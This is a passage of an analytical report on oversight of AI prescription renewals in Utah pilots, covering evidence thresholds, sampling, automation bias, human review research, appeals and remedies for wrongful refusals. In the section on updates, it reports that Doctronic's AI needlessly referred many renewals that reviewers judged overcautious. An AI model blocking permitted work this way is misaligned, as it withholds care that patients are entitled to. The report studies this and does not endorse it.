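The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) made a better case in a memo two weeks later by comparing the AI with ordinary prescription renewals. In many practices, a covering doctor works through a queue of requests with little review of recent tests. Utah pharmacists may already hand out an emergency supply without asking the prescriber. Requiring Doctronic to have the full medical record would hold it to a standard that much ordinary care doesn't meet, and would shut out some of the roughly 22% of Utah adults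 without a primary care provider.

The office also conceded the critics' main point, that a pharmacy record shows which medicines a patient collected but not the failing kidneys or new diagnosis that a medical record might show, and that such changes matter most in the long-term illnesses the pilot covers. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment. It argued that the drug list already excluded drugs that need routine lab monitoring, yet it proposed that patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel have current lab results on file and see a doctor at about day 90.

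The office and the board now have a joint working group. The office also changed when a doctor may stop approving renewals in advance. Originally, the whole drug list would have moved to review afterwards at the same time. Now each group of drugs needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own and the office's approval before it can move.

Doctronic was still in the first phase in about August 2026. Its 12 months ended in October, and any extension needed a new decision by the office. There seems to be no public record of an extension or a move to the second phase.

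### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla began prescribing acne treatments in Utah on 5 October 2026. According to HealthDay (2026), patients scan their face with its app and fill in their medical history, and the software scores the acne, chooses among eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Fixed rules that the AI can't override, called *hard stops*, block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

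| | Doctronic, as signed | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, two doctors each |
| Doctors review each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Doctors check a sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Pass mark | None in the agreement | 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

The 95% in the table comes from the state's FAQ, which requires it "across hundreds of cases" before a company can apply for lighter review. A stage of 100 patients won't produce hundreds of cases unless most patients get several prescriptions. Otherwise, either doctors keep approving prescriptions beyond the hundredth patient, or Nolla can move to the next stage with less evidence than the FAQ describes.

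Another of the state's pilots has a stricter threshold of more than 98% agreement over 250 requests, then more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. A lower threshold for acne is reasonable, since the most likely side effects of the creams are redness, dryness and peeling.

August AI needs the regulators' written approval before it reduces human oversight. It renews prescriptions for about 148 drugs, according to Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026). Its software serves stable adults and screens them for suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

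Nolla met the medical board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews. That avoids one of the weaknesses in Doctronic's results.

### What a pass mark can prove

Suppose doctors agree with 95 of Nolla's first 100 prescriptions. That result is compatible with a true agreement rate of roughly 89% to 98%. An AI with a true rate of 92% would reach at least 95 out of 100 about 18% of the time, but over 500 cases it would reach 95% less than 1% of the time. If the company is allowed to keep counting until the running figure reaches 95%, a weak system gets many more chances to pass.

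Serious harm is harder to rule out because it is rare. The arithmetic is the same as for the missed skin cancers: if each prescription has a probability $p$ of causing harm, the chance of seeing none in $n$ prescriptions is $(1-p)^n$. Researchers usually treat a value of $p$ as implausible once this chance falls below 5%. The highest plausible rate is then about 3 divided by the number of cases:

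| Cases without serious harm | Rate of harm still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | Up to 3% |
| 250 (one Doctronic drug group) | Up to 1.2% |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | Up to 0.6% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two phases, as signed) | Up to 0.24% |

A 1.2% rate of serious harm, about one patient in 80, would be a disaster for a blood thinner. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 cases without harm, more than a small pilot is likely to include. Such a pilot can show that an AI is not very dangerous, but protection against rare disasters has to come from hard stops and a short drug list. The table's figures also hold only if someone would have noticed the harm. A kidney problem can take months to show, and a patient may not connect it with a prescription renewal.

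The 250 prescriptions may provide less evidence than prescriptions for 250 separate patients would. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people return right away for a second or third medicine. If one patient renews three medicines, all three renewals rely on the same medical history, so if the software misunderstood it, all three may be wrong.

Sampling gives the weakest evidence. If each prescription has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, a monthly sample of 100 has a 61% chance of containing no errors. After six months, there is still a 5% chance that reviewers have seen none. At 1,000 prescriptions a month, about 30 patients would have received a wrong one by then.

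A rule that sets only a percentage also gives the least information when the service is small. Ten per cent of 50 prescriptions is five, and finding no errors in five is almost no evidence that the error rate is low. A better rule would be "10% or 200 cases, whichever is more", with every case checked if there are fewer than 200. Reviewers can also check more prescriptions for the riskiest drugs, but they still need a random sample of all prescriptions to estimate the overall error rate.

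### Why agreement with a doctor is not correctness

Utah officials told the board in their *Healthcare AI* slides that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a sensible comparison, because no system can agree with all doctors if they disagree among themselves. But equal rates can hide very different mistakes. For example, two doctors might agree in 95 of 100 cases and disagree in the other five about whether a 13-month-old blood test is too old. The AI might also agree with them in 95 cases, but differ in the other five because it missed that the patient was pregnant.

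The doctor and the AI can also agree and both be wrong. Doctronic's reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If the software doesn't ask about a recent hospital stay, the doctor doesn't hear about it either, and the case is counted as agreement.

To find such errors, a doctor has to phone some randomly chosen patients, take their history again and check their medical records without knowing the AI's answer. The state could also track patients' outcomes, such as how many went to hospital or had another doctor stop the drug within 90 days, and compare them with those of similar patients who renewed in the ordinary way. This takes longer than counting agreements, and some outcomes, such as a skin cancer missed in a clinic where software discharges patients, can take years to appear.

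As with the pymetrics hiring models, a good overall figure can hide one group's bad results. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients use Doctronic in English and 100 in Spanish. If doctors agree with the AI in 97% of the English cases and 77% of the Spanish ones, the overall rate is exactly 95%, and the AI would pass.

In a sample of 100, only about ten patients would be Spanish speakers, and agreement in eight of those ten is compatible with a true rate of 49% to 94%. Reviewers therefore need to check far more cases from small groups than a proportional sample would include. For Nolla, the obvious groups to check are skin tones, because the software scores faces and redness is harder to see on dark skin. The office has said it will look later at how Doctronic's pilot affects particular groups of patients. It would be better to do so before the doctors stop approving each renewal, because afterwards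 the system's errors will fall on patients in the group it handles worst.

The state now counts each group of drugs separately for the same reason. Under the old rule, 240 renewals of blood pressure tablets and statins and ten of blood thinners would have been enough to move every group to the next stage.

### How reviewers change

Automation bias tends to grow as reviewers see the AI get many cases right, and it distorts tests that measure how often reviewers agree with the AI. Suppose the AI is wrong in 6% of cases. A doctor who catches every error agrees with 94% of its outputs, so the AI fails a test that requires 95%. A tired doctor who catches only 60% of the errors agrees with 96.4%, so the AI passes. If agreement rises over several months while the software stays the same, the most likely explanations are that the cases got easier or that the doctors are checking less carefully.

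People may also lose the skill of working without AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before it was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall. Still, it is a reason for caution about any plan that relies on doctors to take over again after a year of sampling.

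Working with the AI can also improve reviewers, who may learn that it is weak on, say, patients with several illnesses. The organisation can find out which is happening by giving a random tenth of cases to a doctor who doesn't see the AI's answer. If reviewers who see the AI's answer agree with it in 96% of cases, and those who don't see it reach the same answer in 90%, the six-point gap is probably the AI's influence. Planted test cases measure reviewers' attention more directly.

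### What to watch after an update

All the evidence from a pilot is about the version the doctors reviewed. Doctronic's agreement provides for regular updates and for feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, but no clause requires an updated version to return to an earlier phase. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, the Stanford law professor, warned that vendors may be able to make significant changes to a tool after its adoption with less scrutiny.

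Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medicines, since reviewers found many referrals overcautious. If the AI then renews the 87 prescriptions it needlessly referred, it will probably also renew some of the 193 it rightly referred, because it didn't distinguish between them before. The tuned system may well be better overall, but the 91% figure would no longer apply to it. To its credit, the state has called the overcaution welcome and said it isn't in a hurry to reduce it.

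A good test of an update is to run both versions on the same recent requests. If they give the same answer in 9,800 of 10,000 cases, doctors need to judge only the 200 where they differ, without knowing which version gave which answer. Both versions may still be wrong where they agree, but the update didn't make those answers worse.

Once the new version is live, the organisation should first watch how often it approves requests. Approvals can be counted every day because nobody has to judge the cases. At 1,000 requests a week, chance alone will seldom move a 72% renewal rate by more than about three points. A jump to 80% would therefore show within a week, while a doubling of the error rate from 0.5% to 1% could go unnoticed for months in a sample of 100. The organisation should count approvals separately for each drug group and patient group, and track how often patients and pharmacists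 ask for a human. A steady approval rate doesn't prove that the AI is safe, because it could start renewing the wrong prescriptions while approving as many as before.

Doctronic also has a second language model check every conversation, including those no doctor will see, though this model may miss the same problems as the first.

The same checks are useful even when nobody has changed the software itself. A supplier can change the underlying model, a new drug interaction can make old guidance wrong, and patients can learn which answers get a renewal.

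### When to return to human decisions

The triggers for returning to human review are best chosen before the handover, when nobody has yet grown used to the savings. If Nolla or the other company whose AI plans treatment has a severe adverse event, a critical failure or a data breach, it must tell regulators within 24 hours and return to human review of every case. Doctronic's signed agreement has no automatic trigger. The office can demand more reports and a plan, or end the agreement at any time, but it has to notice the problem first, and Doctronic reports monthly.

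The state also stops a pilot from advancing when it misses a benchmark. That rule needs a counterpart for a pilot that has already advanced. Reasonable triggers for going back would be:

- one serious harm that the AI probably caused, or one missed hard stop;
- two or more wrong outcomes in a monthly sample of 100;
- a jump in the approval rate that nobody can explain within a few days;
- an update that went live without the comparison;
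- a month in which the reviewers didn't finish the sample.

The second trigger involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed rises in the error rate. If the error rate is an acceptable 0.5%, two errors will occur by chance in about one month in 11, causing roughly one false alarm a year. If the rate rises to 2%, the trigger will detect the rise in 60% of months. Waiting for three errors would cut false alarms to about one in six years, but would detect the rise in only a third of months. For prescriptions, one needless return to human review a year seems worth accepting to detect a rise sooner.

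A false alarm causes less disruption if only part of the system returns to human review. If all the errors involve blood thinners, doctors can approve those prescriptions again while the AI continues to renew statins.

Returning to full human review also requires enough doctors. A service that renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and samples 10% needs enough doctors for 1,000 checks, and reviewing every renewal would require ten times as many at once. Without a reserve of doctors, patients would run out of tablets while waiting, and some managers would delay the return for that reason. Utah's existing rules partly address this, since a pharmacist may supply up to 30 days of a non-controlled drug that the patient already takes and has on file at the pharmacy. That would give doctors time to work through the queue and use the logs to recheck the renewals that the AI issued after the fault began.

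## Making human review and appeals correct mistakes

Bringing reviewers back protects people only if the reviewers catch the AI's mistakes. Researchers have tested this many times, usually by showing people an AI's answer and asking them for their own.

### What happens when people check an AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average results divided by the typical spread of individual results. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, a medium to large gain) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

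That average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, working together beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). One of the experiments used the same set-up for different tasks, and two of them show the contrast:

| Share of correct answers | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
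| Classifying photos of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate with birds and hotel reviews. It misidentified 27 in 100 birds, while people and the AI together misidentified ten, so people corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors. With hotel reviews, people changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. An organisation that hands a decision to an AI because it is better than people at making it should therefore expect less from its human reviewers.

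The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), have since covered 420 papers on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the results are similar to those of the earlier analysis, which included almost none of the same papers.

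Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the work, though the experiments may have differed in other ways too. This somewhat supports letting software settle clear approvals and giving people the remaining cases, instead of having both judge everything.

These averages don't justify removing a reviewer who checks only refusals, because that reviewer can't create a wrongful refusal. A caseworker can also phone a clinic for a missing test result, an option that people judging hotel reviews in an experiment didn't have.

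### The case against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that staff can override it, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although most research suggests they cannot. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. When US judges departed from the advice of risk-scoring software, they often did so to detain people it had recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

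Green's larger complaint is that requiring a human reviewer makes a bad system look safe and shifts blame from the managers who chose it to the staff who operate it. He would make agencies show evidence that their form of review works, and then win public approval, before they use the system. This would slow adoption, but an agency that already runs a shadow test could collect much of the evidence during the test.

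He also cites an exception. Staff who used a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

Doctors have made similar complaints more recently. In a June 2026 Viewpoint in *The Lancet*, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues call human oversight of medical AI "symbolic reassurance", according to Pakenham-Walsh (2026) in *Who's really in the loop?*. One reason they give is that clinicians work under constraints that leave them unable to question the software's output. The Viewpoint is an argument and reports no new experiment.

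### When the AI is biased

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues directly tested whether people correct a biased AI in hiring. They recruited 575 people online in the US and got usable data from 528, most of whom had little or no hiring experience. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white, two equally qualified candidates were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified.

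Without AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. The researchers then added simulated AI recommendations that favoured one group. When the AI recommended only white or only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, about 90% of participants' selections had a majority from the favoured group. When the bias was milder, participants chose candidates from each group at close to the rate the AI recommended them. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted their choices towards them.

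The four candidates were about equally good, so each choice a participant made was defensible, and the bias appears only when someone adds up hundreds of choices. A recruiter who reads one application at a time can't see it. Employers have to look for this kind of error in the totals, using the name-swap and group comparisons that auditors use, rather than rely on reviewers to find it.

In a European Commission experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. They followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, according to an early abstract of the study. Their override rate of nearly half would have looked healthy, even though they didn't reject unfair advice more often than fair advice. The fair AI reduced gender bias but didn't remove it, according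 to the EU Policy Lab (2025), which suggests that repairing the AI did more good than supervising it.

Results from a working recruitment platform are more encouraging. Kaya (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared candidate lists from recruiters' own searches, from AI matching, and from the two combined. Recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more human deliberation was associated with fairer results. Kaya works for Jobindex, a Danish job site. The comparison also wasn't a randomised experiment, so recruiters may have spent longer on vacancies that differed in other ways.

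### What a reviewer needs

A comment in *npj Digital Medicine*, summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, lists four conditions for real oversight of medical AI: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. The conditions are sensible, but the evidence for them is uneven, and an organisation has to turn each into something it can check.

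It is easiest to check whether reviewers have enough time. An office that handles 2,000 cases a day and allows six minutes for each needs 200 hours of review a day. If a reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day, that takes 34 people. With eight reviewers, the office can give each case less than a minute and a half, regardless of its policy. It could instead let the AI approve 1,700 clear cases and send the other 300 to people. If these harder cases take 15 minutes each, the office needs 75 hours of review a day, or 13 reviewers.

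Demand also varies. On a day with 2,400 cases, the 34 reviewers must either cut their time to about five minutes per case or leave about 360 cases until the next day. In most offices, it is safer to keep the time per case fixed and let the queue grow, because people can see a queue but not a hurried review. In triage, where waiting can kill, the office needs spare reviewers.

*Forming a view first.* A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's answer tends to make errors on different cases than the AI does. Suppose the AI gets 5% of the 2,000 cases wrong, the reviewer gets 8% wrong, and their errors are unrelated. They would disagree on 244 cases and agree on a wrong answer in eight. If a second reviewer settles the 244, also with 8% errors, about 28 wrong decisions go out, compared with 100 from the AI alone. The extra work is about 24 hours a day.

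In practice, the AI's errors and the reviewer's overlap more than this, because an illegible lab report can mislead both. The benefit also disappears if the reviewer drops her own answer as soon as she sees the AI's. An office should therefore record both her first and final answers, and count how often she switched and in which direction. If it can't get a full first judgement on every case, it can require one only for refusals.

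Reviewers need the full file because the AI's summary may be incomplete, but access alone isn't enough. Wilson's participants had every résumé in front of them and still followed the AI. An explanation of the AI's reasoning is a poor substitute for the file. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in their 2024 analysis, but their 2026 analysis linked explanations to larger gains over people working alone.

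*No penalty for disagreeing.* *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who looks at a thyroid scan and sees a harmless cyst that an AI has marked as probable cancer. If she overrules the AI, she has to document and justify skipping the biopsy, and she is open to blame if the AI turns out to be right. Agreeing with it may mean an unnecessary procedure for the patient, but it involves much less work and risk for her. An organisation can reduce this imbalance by asking for the same short written reason whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees. For benefits or insurance, it can also let reviewers approve with one click but require a reason for every refusal. The *Lancet* Viewpoint also proposes moving legal liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

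### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

An office can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some. It takes past cases with known correct answers, attaches wrong recommendations, and mixes them into the review queue. It must remove these cases before any letter goes to a claimant.

Suppose an office plants 50 wrongful refusals among the cases its reviewers check in a month, and they catch 20, a catch rate of 40%. In the same month they reverse 60 real refusals, all of them rightly. The override rate alone can't show how many wrongful refusals they missed, but if they catch real errors at the same 40% rate, the AI produced about 150 and 90 went out uncorrected. The estimate is rough, because 20 out of 50 is compatible with a true catch rate of 28% to 54%, or about 50 to 155 missed refusals.

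The method depends on planted errors being as hard to spot as real ones. If they are so obvious that reviewers catch 80%, the same calculation gives only 15 missed wrongful refusals, so the office will underestimate the problem. The best errors to plant are real mistakes found on appeal. The office should also plant some cases in which the AI's refusal is right. Otherwise, reviewers could score well by reversing every refusal.

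Wilson and colleagues' unqualified candidate was a simple version of this. Participants chose that candidate in 345 of 2,300 rounds (15%), and the researchers excluded those rounds from their analysis. Because the AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, the test measured attention rather than the ability to resist bad advice.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. A reviewer who checks 60 files a day from an AI that is wrong 1% of the time will see a real error only about every other day. Reviewers should know that the office plants errors. Managers should look at the team's results before any individual's, because ten planted cases are too few to show that a reviewer who catches seven is better than one who catches five.

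More training, the obvious response to a low catch rate, has a weak record. Green reports that automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Wilson's participants chose about 13% more candidates who defied racial stereotypes if they had first taken a test of their unconscious associations, but the individual comparisons weren't statistically significant. Changing the work itself is more promising, whether by giving reviewers fewer cases, hiding the recommendation until they have decided, or no longer letting the AI issue refusals.

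### What appeals correct

Any reviewer will miss some wrongful refusals, and the person refused then has to object. Green criticizes this for putting the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the means or the knowledge to object.

The best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers refused 4.1 million requests that year in whole or in part, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals (about 470,000), and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those (about 380,000). Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million. If one in ten of those was wrong, that would be about 360,000 wrong refusals, nearly as many as insurers reversed on appeal.

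The newer figures are less complete. KFF found that in 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that were appealed. The insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, so nobody can work out what share of all refusals they corrected. The drop from 80.7% to 67% isn't good evidence of a trend, because the 2025 figures cover fewer insurers and KFF weighted them by enrolment. Neither set of figures separates the refusals in which AI played a part. A bill in Congress would make plans report how many requests they refuse with the help of AI or similar technology.

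With round numbers, if people appeal 10% of refusals and win 80% of those appeals, the appeals correct 8% of all refusals. The rate of error among the other 90% stays unknown, and it changes the picture completely. The table shows 1,000 refusals, assuming that the 20 failed appeals were rightly refused:

| Share of unappealed refusals that are wrong | Wrongful refusals among the 900 | All wrongful refusals | Share that appeals corrected |
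|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 80 | 100% |
| 15% | 135 | 215 | 37% |
| 30% | 270 | 350 | 23% |
| 80% | 720 | 800 | 10% |

The overturn rate is 80% in every row.

The share of appeals that succeed doesn't show what share of all refusals were wrong, because people with stronger cases are probably more likely to appeal. Among large Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, patients appealed 1.6% of refusals at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS Health. Kaiser reversed 51% of the appealed refusals, and CVS more than 90%, according to California Insider. Appeals therefore reversed fewer than one in 100 of Kaiser's refusals and about 18 in 100 of CVS's, but these figures don't show which insurer wrongly refused more people.

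An appeal can also succeed even if the first decision was not a misjudgement. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. The patient waited either way, but the insurer would need to fix its request form if a document was missing, and its software if the software misjudged the request.

An organisation can raise its overturn rate by making appeals harder. If 100 people appeal and 80 win, the rate is 80%. If a longer form deters half of them, and people with weaker cases are more likely to give up, 45 of the remaining 50 might win. The rate rises to 90%, but the number of successful appeals falls from 80 to 45.

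### Re-deciding refusals that nobody appealed

To find mistakes that appeals miss, an organisation can wait until the appeal deadline has passed, then have someone reassess a random sample of the refusals that nobody challenged. The reviewer shouldn't know the first outcome, so the sample needs to include some approved cases.

Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 refusals, of which 1,000 are appealed and 800 are reversed. It re-decides 200 of the 9,000 that nobody appealed and finds 30 (15%) wrong. The true share is probably between 11% and 21%, so about 960 to 1,850 of the 9,000 were wrongly refused, compared with the 800 people whom appeals helped. At half an hour a case, re-deciding the 200 takes 100 hours.

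Re-reading the file finds only the errors visible in it. If the AI refused because a scan was missing, a second reader will refuse too, and the refusal will look correct. For some of the sample, staff should phone the patient or clinic to ask for what was missing, and count these cases separately. It also helps to have two people judge some of the cases, since a 15% error rate means little if the judges disagree 20% of the time. Anyone the sample shows was wrongly refused should then get what they were owed.

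A random sample of 200 in the first months would have shown Michigan's unemployment agency that most of its unappealed fraud findings were wrong.

Organisations can also make some appeals automatic. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer without the patient asking. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in 2025, compared with 47% for Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% for insurers on the federal marketplace. Neither of those two groups has the automatic step. KFF reports that a federal inspector suggested the prospect of outside review makes insurers look harder at the first appeal. The programmes also differ in their patients and services, so the gap in reversal rates is only weak evidence of this effect.

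Whoever decides an appeal should be able to reach a different decision from the first. If a second doctor at the same company gets the same AI summary, an omission in it may lead to the same refusal twice.

### Notices that people can use

People can contest a decision effectively only if they know what it was based on. Suppose an insurer refuses to cover a man's back injection because it is "not medically necessary." That reason gives him nothing to check. A usable notice would tell him that the rule requires six weeks of physiotherapy, that his file shows only two, and that the two-week figure came from his clinic's notes of 3 March. He could then see that the notes leave out the four weeks he did elsewhere, and his clinic could send the proof the same day.

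Since January 2026 US insurers have had to give specific reasons when they refuse prior authorisation, California Insider reports. A specific reason is the core of the notice, but the man also needs to know:

- whether a person judged his case, and what part software played;
- which facts the decision relied on and where they came from;
- what evidence would change the outcome;
- how to object, by when, and how to reach someone who can change the decision;
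- what happens to his treatment or payments in the meantime.

The notice should also go to the clinic, since the clinic holds most of the evidence. Fraud checks are harder to explain, because a full account of what raised suspicion would help other people commit fraud. But the authority can withhold the weights in its model and still give the facts it relied on. For example, a parent accused of claiming for childcare that never took place needs to know which invoice the authority doubts.

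### Keeping a record of what the system knew

An insurer reviewing an old refusal needs the information that existed when the decision was made. Knight, in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, argues that most health plans can produce a log entry showing that someone looked at a case, and can cite today's grounds for refusal, but can't show the data, rules and recommendation from the time. CureIS Healthcare, which produced the article, is a vendor in this field and has an interest in the problem looking large. But the problem is real, because coverage rules, prices and patient records all change.

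For each decision, the record should hold the facts the system used, the version of the rules and the model, any score and threshold, and the recommendation. If a person was involved, it should also hold what they saw on screen, how long they had the file open and what they changed. If the system uses a language model, the organisation has to save the output and the instructions that led to it, because running the same request again a year later may give a different answer, particularly if the supplier has replaced the model.

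Such records contain sensitive data and cost money to protect, so an organisation can't keep them all forever. A sensible minimum retention period is the time allowed for appeals plus the time errors usually take to be discovered, which is months for a refused payment and years for a missed skin cancer.

### Repairing the cases of people who never complained

When someone wins an appeal, most organisations correct only that case. Good records allow them to look for other people affected by the same fault. If one person in ten appeals, each successful appeal over a shared fault suggests that about nine more people had the same problem and did not appeal.

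Suppose an insurer reverses 12 refusals in a month because its AI read "stopped the drug because of side effects" as "has not tried the drug". Staff should take these steps:

1. Stop the AI from refusing on that ground.
2. Search the records for every refusal in which the AI relied on it.
3. Have people re-decide those cases.
4. Contact the patients and put things right, without making them apply.
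5. Fix the fault and add some of the cases to the planted errors.

The second step is possible only if each record gives the reason for refusal in searchable form. Knight similarly argues that if reviewers keep reversing the same type of recommendation, the rule, data, model or workflow probably needs to change.

The right remedy depends on the mistake. An insurer that wrongly refused to pay a bill can pay it, or reimburse patients who paid it themselves. A patient who missed an injection eight months ago may no longer want it, may have had surgery instead, or may be in more pain, so someone has to call and ask. If these patients had to fill in a form instead, many would not do it. Only about a quarter of the people affected by Robodebt registered for the second settlement.

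Sometimes the best fix is to stop requiring a decision at all. In 2025, Massachusetts ordered insurers to report detailed figures on prior authorisation by type of service. It then banned prior authorisation for a range of treatments within insurers' networks, including physiotherapy and, for cancer patients, radiology. KFF reports that some of these treatments had drawn the most requests and had high approval rates, so patients had been waiting for approval that was nearly always given.
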